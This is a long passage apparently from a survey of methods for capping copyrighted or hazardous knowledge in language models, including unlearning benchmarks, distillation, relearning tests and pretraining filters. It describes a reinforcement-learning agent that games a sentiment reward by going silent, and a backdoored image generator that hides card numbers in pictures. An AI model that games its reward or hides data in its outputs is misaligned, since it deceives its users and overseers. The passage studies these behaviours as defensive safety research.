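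With $\varepsilon=5$ and 200,000 works, $e^{\varepsilon}N$ is about 30 million. If we ignore $\delta$, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about three in a billion. Cohen guesses that a conscientious person can get their clean-room risk to between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. He thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to train a language model from scratch "hopeless".

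### When the protected thing is knowledge

NAF was a rule for texts and pictures, and its mathematics relies on their being long, but a dangerous fact can be short. If a model trained without virology papers answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a tolerance of three bits allows the capped model to answer correctly 80% of the time. On a four-option test where the reference model guesses at random, two bits allow a perfect score. The tolerance of 500 bits that worked for pictures would allow almost any answer to almost any question.

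Copyright also protects an author's wording but not the ideas, and Vyas and colleagues' method lets ideas through, as they intended. If a developer splits a library at random, both halves contain virology papers, and both models learn the findings that many papers repeat. Both models then give those findings a high probability, so the smaller of the two probabilities is still high. The developer could instead put all the virology into one half, but then the model trained on the other half is trained without virology, and the developer could release that model without using the algorithm.

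The clean-room comparison carries over better, because it covers the whole exchange and can include people who mean harm. One would fix what an attacker knows at the start, then limit how much more often they succeed with the real model than they would with one that lacks the virology papers. That is close to a formal definition of uplift. An attacker isn't "blameless", but Cohen's inequality doesn't depend on the user's motives. The inequality still fails, because virology papers repeat one another's findings and so the dataset can't be golden.

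NAF also doesn't restrict what the parameters contain. Vyas and colleagues note that a compliant system may contain a full description of its training data, so long as it doesn't output that data. This may be acceptable for copyright, but it isn't for an open-weight model with dangerous knowledge, because anyone who downloads $q_1$ and $q_2$ can run either of them without the step that combines them.

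### Limits on what an agent does

The same inequality can apply to actions. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to a program that always picks the action with the highest score. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a program that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

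A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution. Each action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely, and the others have no chance of being picked. The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from imitating the traders. For $q=1\%$, a crash that traders would cause once in a million trades happens at most once in 10,000. In NAF's terms, this limits the maximum divergence to $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits.

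The guarantee has the same weakness over many steps. An agent that makes ten such choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions $100^{10}$ times as likely as the traders would. If the traders' rarest actions could do unlimited damage, even a single hundredfold increase in their probability may be too much. A cap on hazardous knowledge built this way would use what people do without the system as the base, and someone would have to estimate how often they already succeed at something terrible.

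Developers of language models use a looser version of this idea. After a model has learned to predict human text, they often train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well. To stop the model from drifting into strange behavior, they penalize its KL divergence from the original model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Michael Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why this can fail even when the people who wrote the text are entirely trustworthy.

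The original model only approximates those humans. Suppose a person would never take some action, but the model, having limited data, gives it a probability of 1%. The model is very close to the person, and an agent that takes the action 1% of the time matches the model exactly. Yet the agent's KL divergence from the person is infinite, because it does something the person never would. Even if the agent took the action every time, that would account for only 6.6 bits of its allowed divergence from the model.

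Michael Cohen and colleagues then prove a stronger result about an idealized imitator whose hypotheses about human behavior include every possible computer program. In a new situation, this imitator assigns some probability to people suddenly pursuing the reward by any means, because that rule is simple and consistent with all the data. An agent can therefore wait for a new situation and then pursue the reward by any means. How much this makes it diverge from the imitator depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the situation and the goal. More human data helps very little, because simple situations that have never occurred before keep turning up.

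Their experiment with a real model was less dramatic. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Mixtral, an open-weight language model, played the student and also served as the base model. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits) for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned a safe, neutral score. Switching to silence drew heavily on the budget at first, but once the conversation had gone quiet, the base model was also likely to stay silent, so continuing used almost none. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's transcript better 89% of the time.

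With a limit of 10 nats, the agent was silent less often but still used most of its allowed divergence to reach silence. That limit allows behavior the base model would show about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 acts this way. Longer conversations didn't weaken the effect, so the researchers advise developers to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token. For a cap on knowledge, this means that a reference model's small leftover probabilities matter. If a virology-free model gives the right answer 1% of the time only because it can't rule that answer out, a system that searches for the answer can give it with little divergence from the reference model.

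The proposed remedy is an imitator that considers every explanation of the human data that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them does. If the true explanation is among them, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans would, so staying close to the imitator also means staying close to the humans. This resembles taking the smaller of $q_1$ and $q_2$, except that the lowest probabilities, which add up to less than one, are not scaled up. The remainder is the probability that the system asks a human for help. In the lookup-table example, the system would say "vermilion" once in 1,000 times and otherwise ask. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a large model.

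### Consensus among several models

Both NAF and KL limits require someone to identify a trustworthy reference model. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes only that some models in a group are safe, and doesn't require knowing which.

Suppose a developer has three models and believes that at least two are safe. A program picks one of the three at random, draws a reply from it, and calculates the probability that each model would give that reply. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all three. If it rejects the reply, it tries again, up to $R$ times, and gives no answer if every attempt fails. A reply that only one model would give is almost never accepted, because its two lowest probabilities are very small.

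Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe reply is at most $R$ times the average for the two safest models, whatever the third model does and however "unsafe" is defined. If the two safest models each produce harmful code once in a million replies and $R$ is 4, the limit is four in a million. When the program uses only the lowest probability, Kalai and colleagues' method closely matches that of Vyas and colleagues, except that it can decline to answer.

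Consensus sampling was tested on a danger that inspecting the output can't reveal. One of three image generators hid a 20-digit card number in every picture it made, so picking a generator at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with $R=1$ and for none with $R=4$. This was an easy case because the bad generator gave its own pictures a probability of one and everything else zero. With 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

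The drawback is that the safe models have to give similar probabilities to the same replies. Their overlap is the sum, over all replies, of the lower of their two probabilities. If the overlap is 0.2, the guaranteed limit on the share of prompts left unanswered after $R$ attempts is $0.9^R$. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 44 attempts, which also raises the limit on risk to 44 times the baseline. Two language models that write long replies may have almost no overlap, because there are so many ways to say the same thing. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that always answers, partly by excluding models that it identifies as unsafe for a task. But Kalai and colleagues prove that, for a fixed group of models, the risk of any method that always answers must rise as overlap falls. The variant therefore depends on excluding the right models.

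Consensus suits faults that are peculiar to one model, such as a planted backdoor, but hazardous knowledge is usually shared between models. If all three models learned virology from the same public papers, they will agree on the answer and the program will pass it on. The method caps this knowledge only if enough of the models trained without it. Even then, Kalai and colleagues calculate that a single reply can leak at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits from the untrusted models, which is 2.3 bits for $R=4$, and they warn that the leaks add up over repeated use.

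### Anchoring a strong model to a weaker one

The most practical of these methods, *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), avoids splitting the data by keeping the output of a strong model that may have memorized copyrighted books close to that of a small model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it finds the distribution closest to the strong model's that stays within a set KL divergence of the small model's. The result is a weighted blend of the two, which stays near the strong model's distribution where they agree and shifts toward the small model's where they disagree sharply.

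Each token adds a fixed allowance for diverging from the small model, and later tokens can use whatever earlier ones leave unused. If the strong model gives the prompt a much higher probability than the small one does, as it might for the first line of a famous novel, the available allowance starts below zero. The first words then come from the small model alone, which helps because copying tends to begin early. The allowances add up to a total limit $K$ for the whole text, so the output satisfies the KL version of NAF.

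He and colleagues tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They paired the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 1.8-billion-parameter model they had trained. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, a judge model rated the writing 4.02 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.0 for the small model alone. The combined system ran about 1.1 times slower than Llama alone.

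The theorem explains little of this success, so the evidence that the method works is the copying he and his colleagues measured. They tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 per token over 200 tokens, so $K$ ranged from 20 to 4,000. A typical token carries only a few bits of surprise, so the larger values of $K$ would permit complete copying, and a KL limit is weak against rare events in any case.

They suggest that the same approach could keep any capable model close to a trusted one, for example to enforce safety restrictions. Their results give a reason to doubt that it would hold back knowledge. In short biographies, 9% of the small model's claims were correct, while the anchored system reached 53% at settings that met the same standard for copying. So it was stating facts that were missing from the small model it was anchored to. This is a success for copyright, since nobody owns facts, but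 a cap on virology knowledge would have to prevent it.

The program reacts to the size of the disagreement between the models. Memorized novels produced extreme disagreements much more often than biographies did, so a budget can block the novels and allow the facts. A dangerous fact would probably look like any other fact, so a budget tight enough to stop it would also stop the many harmless facts that an anchor about a fortieth the size of the main model doesn't know. The developer could use a larger anchor that lacks only virology, so that the two models disagree about little else. Openly licensed text may well include virology papers, so the anchor that is safe for copyright isn't necessarily safe for this purpose, and someone would have to build a new one.

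## Unlearned models compared with retrained ones

Anchoring a strong model to a weaker one works only while the developer controls how people run the strong model. A developer who releases the parameters has to change the model itself, and unlearning is the usual way to do that without retraining from scratch. Researchers judge the unlearned model either by whether it scores near chance on a test of the hazardous subject (the absolute target) or by whether it is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the forget set (the relative target).

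A model retrained without virology data can score above chance on a virology test. Suppose the test has four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. The original model scores 65%, and the retrained model scores 40% because it can use general biology to rule out some wrong answers.

| Score after unlearning | Near chance (25%)? | Like the retrained model (40%)? |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | No: knowledge of virology remains |
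| 40% | No | Yes, on this test |
| 25% | Yes | No: the model has lost general biology too, or withholds it |
| 5% | No, far below | No: the model recognizes right answers and avoids them |

A developer who pushes the model's score down to 25%, 15 points below the retrained model's, has damaged the model. Anyone who knows the retrained model's score can also tell from the gap that something was removed, and on which subject. When the goal is to delete personal data, that is itself a leak. A cap on hazardous knowledge, by contrast, sets only an upper limit, so a model at 25% meets it. But the low score is still a warning, because a model can reach it by withholding answers that it could have worked out.

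A retrained model can still score far above chance on the questions left out of its training. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters on 1,000 questions about images, then repeated the fine-tuning without 100 of the questions. The models fine-tuned without those 100 still answered 77–85% of them correctly. Any unlearning method that pushes the score close to chance therefore leaves it far below the retrained model's.

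### TOFU and the statistical test

Retraining a large language model for every unlearning experiment would cost far too much. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this cost by having GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "shadows" and "tides", so the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' professions and other details in advance. They then fine-tuned two existing models, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs.

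No earlier training data mentioned these authors, so a model fine-tuned without some of them has seen no data about the ones left out. Training this reference model takes one short run. The task has three versions, which require a method to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

To compare the unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues calculate a "truth ratio" for every question in the forget set:

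$$R=\frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer, reworded}}$$

They adjust each probability for the answer's length, and they reword the right answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. For example, if the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the right answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. A model that learned about her gives the right answer a much higher probability than the wrong one, so $R$ is small.

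With 20 authors, each model produces 400 of these ratios. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each model's ratios that falls below a given value, and finds the largest gap, $D$, across all values. For example, if 70% of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.8 but only 50% of the reference model's do, $D$ is at least 0.2. The test then converts $D$ into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value "forget quality". A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. When they compared the reference model with a Llama model that had learned all the authors and unlearned none, the p-value was about $2\times10^{-19}$.

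None of the four simple methods tested worked. With two authors to forget, the p-value for Llama never rose above 0.01, below the usual cutoff of 0.05. With more authors, some models reached high p-values, but only after they had become useless. One of them answered a question about an author's future plans with "series behind running running running". In one run examined closely, knowledge less related to the forgotten authors was damaged less. Answers about the other invented authors worsened most, followed by those about real authors, and general knowledge hardly changed.

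The p-value is a poor tolerance for a relative cap because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation $p\approx2e^{-nD^2}$ for $n$ questions and a gap of $D$. With $D$ fixed at 0.2, the p-value is 0.40 for two authors (40 questions), 0.0007 for ten and about $2\times10^{-7}$ for twenty, so the same gap passes easily in the smallest task and fails badly in the other two. A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, which is more likely with fewer questions. A regulator would do better to limit $D$ and require enough questions to measure it.

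### WMDP has no retrained reference

O'Brien and colleagues took their biology test from WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts the full set at about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Researchers usually apply an unlearning method to Zephyr-7B, an existing open-weight model, and report its accuracy on WMDP and on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that the model should keep.

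No one has retrained Zephyr without the hazardous material, and WMDP does not specify which of Zephyr's training documents to leave out. Without a retrained model for comparison, a lower score always counts as better. *EvoMU* (2026), for example, reports one minus the accuracy in biology, and *UnlearningSoup* (2026) also judges forgetting on WMDP by accuracy alone. But favoring long answers raises the biology score, so chance (25%) is not an obvious floor. A model that scores exactly 25% may have lost its tendency to choose long answers as well as its knowledge of virology.

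A third benchmark, MUSE, mixes the two approaches. It uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and it includes a retrained model, which researchers use mainly to check for privacy leaks. For copied passages and remembered facts, they count lower scores as better. *K-Bench* (2026) identifies TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the field's dominant benchmarks and objects that each tests a model through only one output channel, such as its answers to direct questions.

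### Results in 2025 and 2026

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) put the three benchmarks into one toolkit and ranked eight unlearning methods on ten measures. SimNPO, which trains a model to give the unwanted answers a lower probability, ranked first, though the researchers caution that the ranking procedure has limitations.

The researchers also tested the measures. They trained 30 versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on facts about 20 TOFU authors, presented in different ways, and another 30 on similar data without those facts. A good measure should give every model in the first group a higher knowledge score than any model in the second. ROUGE, a common measure of how much of the correct answer's wording a reply contains, ranked the two models correctly in only 79% of the possible pairs with one model from each group. A model can raise its ROUGE score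 by repeating parts of the expected sentence that have nothing to do with the fact. When the researchers trained unlearned models on the forgotten facts again, many regained them faster than the retrained model learned them.

The same unlearning method can give different results on models trained on the same data in a different order. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets. They made four versions of each model, changing only when a dataset of refusals to unsafe requests appeared in the training sequence. They then used the same method to unlearn that dataset from every version. Without it, the four versions would have been trained identically, so the same retrained model is the target for all four.

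The four versions diverged within a few steps. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, one pass of the simplest method lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 14.9 when the dataset had come first and by 2.9 when it had come last. The effect on a mathematics test differed by more than 20% between orders. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a simple linear model, the gap between two such versions eventually grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so they cannot both stay close to the same target.

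The theorem covers only methods that use the forget set alone. Methods that also use the retain set, or that plan for deletion during training, might avoid the limitation it proves. Still, evidence that a procedure brought one model to its baseline does not show that it will do the same for a model with a different training history.

### Copying a model that never saw the data

In all these experiments, the unlearned model might fall short because the unlearning method is weak. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when unlearning meets the relative target almost perfectly. They first trained the reference model, which they call the oracle, and then trained other models to imitate it.

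The researchers chose harmless subjects so that they could control all the training data. In the language experiment, they aimed to remove knowledge of Korean from a model with 100 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. The oracle had the same design but was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four operations, and its oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

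Lee and colleagues then trained the full model to reproduce the oracle's probabilities on English and Korean text until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. The full model then predicted Korean text as a model that had never seen Korean would. For comparison, they trained another model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the same oracle on the same text. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

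All three models now behaved almost identically. The researchers then trained each one a little further on the removed subject. For Korean, this took about eight million tokens, less than 1% of what the full model was originally trained on.

| Model | Experience of the removed subject | Relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | Slow |
| Full model trained to imitate the oracle | Extensive, before imitation | Fast |
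| New model trained to imitate the oracle | Only the oracle's outputs on it | About as slow as the oracle |

The pattern was the same for language and arithmetic, and at every training setting the researchers tried. An unlearning method can therefore match the retrained model's outputs and still leave the old ability easy to recover.

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with teachers made with ordinary unlearning methods, since a developer who already had an oracle could simply release it. One method trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible answers on the unwanted subject. In arithmetic, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from about 87% to 80%. The model quickly regained the lost skill with further training. When the researchers distilled it into a new model, the new model regained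 the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data.

Distillation depends on a good teacher. It helped less after another unlearning method, which scrambles the model's internal activations and left 62% accuracy on the wanted operations and 6.8% on the unwanted ones. But unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering, because it requires examples of the unwanted subject amounting to less than 0.01% of the training data.

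Training a new model from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried a compromise. They shrank the unlearned model's parameters, mixed in random noise, and repaired the damage by distilling from the undamaged version. More noise made the model more resistant but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, the result was as resistant as a retrained model and used 60–80% as much computation.

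The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. On Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters, the compromise slowed relearning of WMDP biology and cybersecurity in every configuration. It also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and several other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's original training. They also had no Gemma model retrained without the hazardous material, so they couldn't show how close the relearning speed came to that baseline.

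### Equal behavior and equal knowledge

A two-parameter example shows how models can behave alike but relearn very differently. Suppose a model has parameters $a$ and $b$ and outputs $a\times b$, where an output of 5 represents the hazardous answer. The original model has $a=1$ and $b=5$. An unlearning method sets $a$ to 0, so the output becomes 0. A new model that never learned the answer has $a=0$ and $b=0.1$, so it also outputs 0.

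Both models are now trained toward an output of 5. At each step, a standard training rule changes $a$ by a small rate times the error times $b$. With a rate of 0.04, the unlearned model's $a$ rises by $0.04\times5\times5=1$, which returns its output to 5 after one step. The new model's $a$ rises by $0.04\times5\times0.1=0.02$, and its output is 0.002. The unlearned model's $b$ still stored the answer, although this could not be seen from its output before the retraining.

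Distillation helps for the same reason. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, which are 0 whatever $b$ is, so it can't learn the stored 5. A real network has millions or billions of parameters instead of two, and researchers can't identify a single one that stores the hidden fact. But further training acts on all of the network's parameters, including those that have no effect on its current answers.

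If people can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers, the cap needs little more than a close match between the unlearned and retrained models' behavior on all the prompts they might try. That match is not enough if people can fine-tune or download the model. A guarantee of $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-unlearning would cover those cases because it compares the models' parameters, and so limits anything people can do with them later.

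Relearning also has to be measured relative to the retrained model. Any model, including the oracle, will learn Korean from enough Korean text. If an unlearned model learns it faster than the retrained model does with the same training, that is a sign of leftover knowledge.

### Comparing the inside of a model

A model's outputs may hide knowledge that remains after unlearning, so a tester can look at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on all ten classes of pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset, then used seven existing methods to make it forget one class.

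Two retrained models never have identical activations, because training is random. Yong and colleagues therefore retrained ten models from different random starts and used all ten as the baseline. They scored how similarly two networks arrange the same pictures internally, on a scale from 0 to 1. On pictures of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained models typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84. It is therefore reasonable to let an unlearned model differ from a retrained one by about as much as retrained models differ from each other.

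| Model | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on other classes | Internal similarity to retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing removed | 98.7% | 98.4% | 0.58 |
| Another retrained model | 0% | 98.7% | 0.80 |
| SCRUB | 0% | 99.0% | 0.52 |
| SSD | 0% | 97.4% | 0.60 |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 96.9% | 0.63 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 97.9% | 0.09 |

The four methods in the last four rows succeed by accuracy, but their internals fall far outside the range of the retrained models, and two of them are less like a retrained model internally than the original model was. An eleventh retrained model, which the researchers held out as a check, fell inside the range. The researchers treat the comparison as one-sided because a model outside the range differs from retrained ones, but a model inside it may still hold the forgotten information somewhere the score does not capture.

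They then trained the models on five pictures of the forgotten class and counted the passes until accuracy on that class reached 90%. Seven of the ten retrained models reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. SSD took 25 to 35 passes, and POUR-D took 15 or 16 in the two of three runs that succeeded, so both had kept something useful for relearning the class. SCRUB needed only four or five passes, but by then it could no longer recognize any of the other nine classes.

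Amnesiac's activations were the least like those of a retrained model, yet it never recovered the class in three attempts. An internal difference shows that unlearning did not reproduce retraining, but the difference may come from leftover knowledge or from damage. A relearning test helps to tell which. These models were small image classifiers that lost a whole class, so the results are weak evidence about how a language model stores a field of science.

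Khan and colleagues found a similar split in much larger models. They made 234 unlearned models with six methods at three strengths. They counted 64 of these as collapsed because accuracy on the retained questions fell below 70%. Of the other 170, 132 scored closer to the retrained model on the forget and retain sets than the original model did, but 159 had activations farther from the retrained model's than the original's were.

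Unlearning sometimes left the knowledge in place. In another experiment with one of the models, the researchers shuffled the answer options during training so that the model would learn the content instead of a letter. They then examined the forgotten science questions that each model got wrong in the original order. The unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in every other order, compared with 6% for the retrained model. On a second set of questions, the difference was small, at 9% compared with 7%.

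### Naming the reference model

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for claims that use a retrained model as their baseline. They would give other names, such as suppression or refusal training, to methods that only stop a model from answering. They classify WMDP as a test of suppression. They also point out that several later papers use TOFU without its reference model and count any failure to reproduce the answer as success, so these papers use an absolute target while presenting it as a relative one.

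For any claim of unlearning, they ask researchers to name the reference model, explain how they made it, report how far the unlearned model is from it, and compare the unlearned model's remaining usefulness with the reference model's. When retraining is too expensive, a developer could use a smaller retrained model or the last version saved before training on the data to be unlearned, and should state what this substitute fails to capture.

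They also want tests of abilities that go beyond the deleted text. Suppose a company trained a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to remove them. The model could refuse to solve any of those problems and still keep the general skill it gained from them. Under the relative standard, it may keep that skill only if the retrained model also has it.

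Critics of this standard can reply that the retrained model may not be what anyone wants, since it may invent answers where it lacks the facts and may still know the forgotten material from other documents. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but treat them as policy questions, separate from whether the influence of the chosen data is gone. For a cap on virology, though, the policy question comes first, because a regulator has to decide which documents count as virology, and the retrained model knows whatever it learns from the rest of the data.

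*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) approximates the retrained model's behavior using pictures that the original model was not trained on. For example, for 16 cat pictures and 16 dog pictures from the forget set, the method picks 16 unseen cat pictures and 16 unseen dog pictures, runs the original model on them, and averages the predictions. It then trains the model to give that average for each of the 32 forgotten pictures, while ordinary training on the retain set keeps the model accurate. The model should then respond to the forgotten pictures as it would to new ones.

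Across several image datasets and network designs, Mirlach and colleagues report a competitive balance between forgetting and accuracy, and results close to those of retrained models on tests of whether a picture was in the training data. Their stand-in for a retrained model, the model's behavior on unseen data, suits the deletion of individual records, which is what they designed it for. It would not work for removing a field of knowledge, because a model that has read thousands of virology papers will also understand a new one. A knowledge cap needs a baseline model that never studied the subject, and behavior on held-out papers can't show how such a model would perform.

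A real retrained model can also fail as a baseline. Khan and colleagues say theirs is "not a gold-standard oracle". It came from one training recipe and one random start, other valid versions exist, and the retained data may contain information related to what they removed. For example, one of their two sources has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because most appear several times with the options in a different order. If researchers split the entries at random, about half of the questions to be forgotten also have a copy in the retain set. The "retrained" model is then trained on much of the material it was meant to exclude, and an unlearned model can match it while still being able to answer those questions.

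## Models trained without the dangerous material

Developers rarely train a second full-scale model just for comparison, but a few research groups have trained language models from scratch without hazardous data. Such a model can be the reference for an unfiltered one, or a developer can release it as the capped product. A reference has to show what knowledge a model would have without the data, while a product only needs its hazardous knowledge to be low enough and to stay that way after people download it.

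### The Deep Ignorance models

The 6.9-billion-parameter models of O'Brien and colleagues are the best-documented examples. Their filter had to sort more than 400 million documents, so it begins with a keyword search, which takes little computation. To build the keyword list, they used a language model to extract technical terms that ordinary text rarely contains, such as "filoviruses", from 15,231 papers on dual-use biology. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. The search kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the total. The strict version of the filter deletes the rest, while a gentler version passes them to a small classifier, trained on labeled examples, and deletes only those the classifier flags. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

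The table compares an unfiltered model with two filtered ones. One of the filtered models used the gentler filter in the last phase of training, which had a higher share of scientific text.

| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
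| Strict filter, gentler in the last phase | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about as well as guessing when the answer options are hidden, and roughly ten points better than guessing when the options are shown. Some of that ten-point margin probably comes from skill at taking tests. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The strictly filtered model still scored 49% on the removed questions.

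The filter may look more thorough than it is, because its list of terms came from a collection that includes the papers the test's questions were based on. The models could know more about related hazardous subjects than their scores suggest.

### Whether the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers to test how easily someone could add the missing knowledge. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterward. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' biothreat scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text.

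The full attack took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues agree that this is little computation but argue that good training material may be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover fairly harmless stand-ins for the real subject, cost over $200,000 to make.

A later experiment found much weaker resistance to relearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for the dangerous material and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. The largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The choice of test probably explains part of the difference. A model can pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which makes them easier to predict, long before it learns enough facts to answer questions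 about them. Anyone setting a cap on relearning therefore has to specify both the training text and the test.

### How filters go wrong

Anthropic tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general tests. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing.

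The researchers had no labeled documents for testing filters, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless ones and tested several classifiers on them. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, which scored 0.96 out of a possible 1. But when they added an instructed classifier as a second check on real data, the model trained on the result scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A regulator who approved a reference model because its classifier tested as accurate could have approved one that did as well on weapons questions as the unfiltered model.

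Deleting whole documents also misses fragments in the documents that remain. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, but short French phrases in some of them were enough to teach it basic French. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual medical tokens and left the rest of each document in place. They compared this with removing whole documents, training models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered each way. To predict medical text as well as their largest models, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation than the model trained with documents removed, and over 7,000 times less than the one trained with tokens removed.

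These ratios can be converted to model sizes because the amount of training text in the experiments grew with the model, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. Either of the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models could serve as "a model trained without medicine", but their medical ability differed widely. By this rule, the one without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the one without medical tokens did about as well as an unfiltered model with only about 20 million.

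Even their best classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens, and small increases in error made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's general ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering limits broad fields of knowledge more effectively than narrow behaviors, so a reference model trained without virology is more realistic than one trained without deception.

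### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

A developer can also train on the hazardous text but confine what the model learns from it to parameters that are easy to delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, another study from Anthropic, reserved a small group of parameters for the unwanted subject. Their program handles text in three ways:

1. If a text carries the unwanted label, training changes only the reserved parameters.
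2. If a text is known to be harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. If the label is uncertain, training proceeds normally.

After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because, once the reserved parameters hold most of the model's knowledge of the subject, further text about it mainly changes those parameters, even without a label. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject and 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabeled. After they zeroed the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which means that less than 1% of the unlabeled text had leaked into the rest of the model. The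 leak shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. At any given level of general performance, it was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, though reaching that level took 5–6% more computation than ordinary training. It needed 92 million tokens of biology, two-thirds of the biology in the original training data, to catch up with an unfiltered model. The filtered models needed about as much, while a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, needed 13 million.

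This approach produces two versions of a model from one training run, one with the subject and one without, so the reduced version could be a reference for the full one with little extra computation. The reduced version only approximates a model that never saw the data, and the evidence comes from very small models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several removable modules attached to a shared core, so that a company can switch on a different set for each group of users.

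### Filtering in released models

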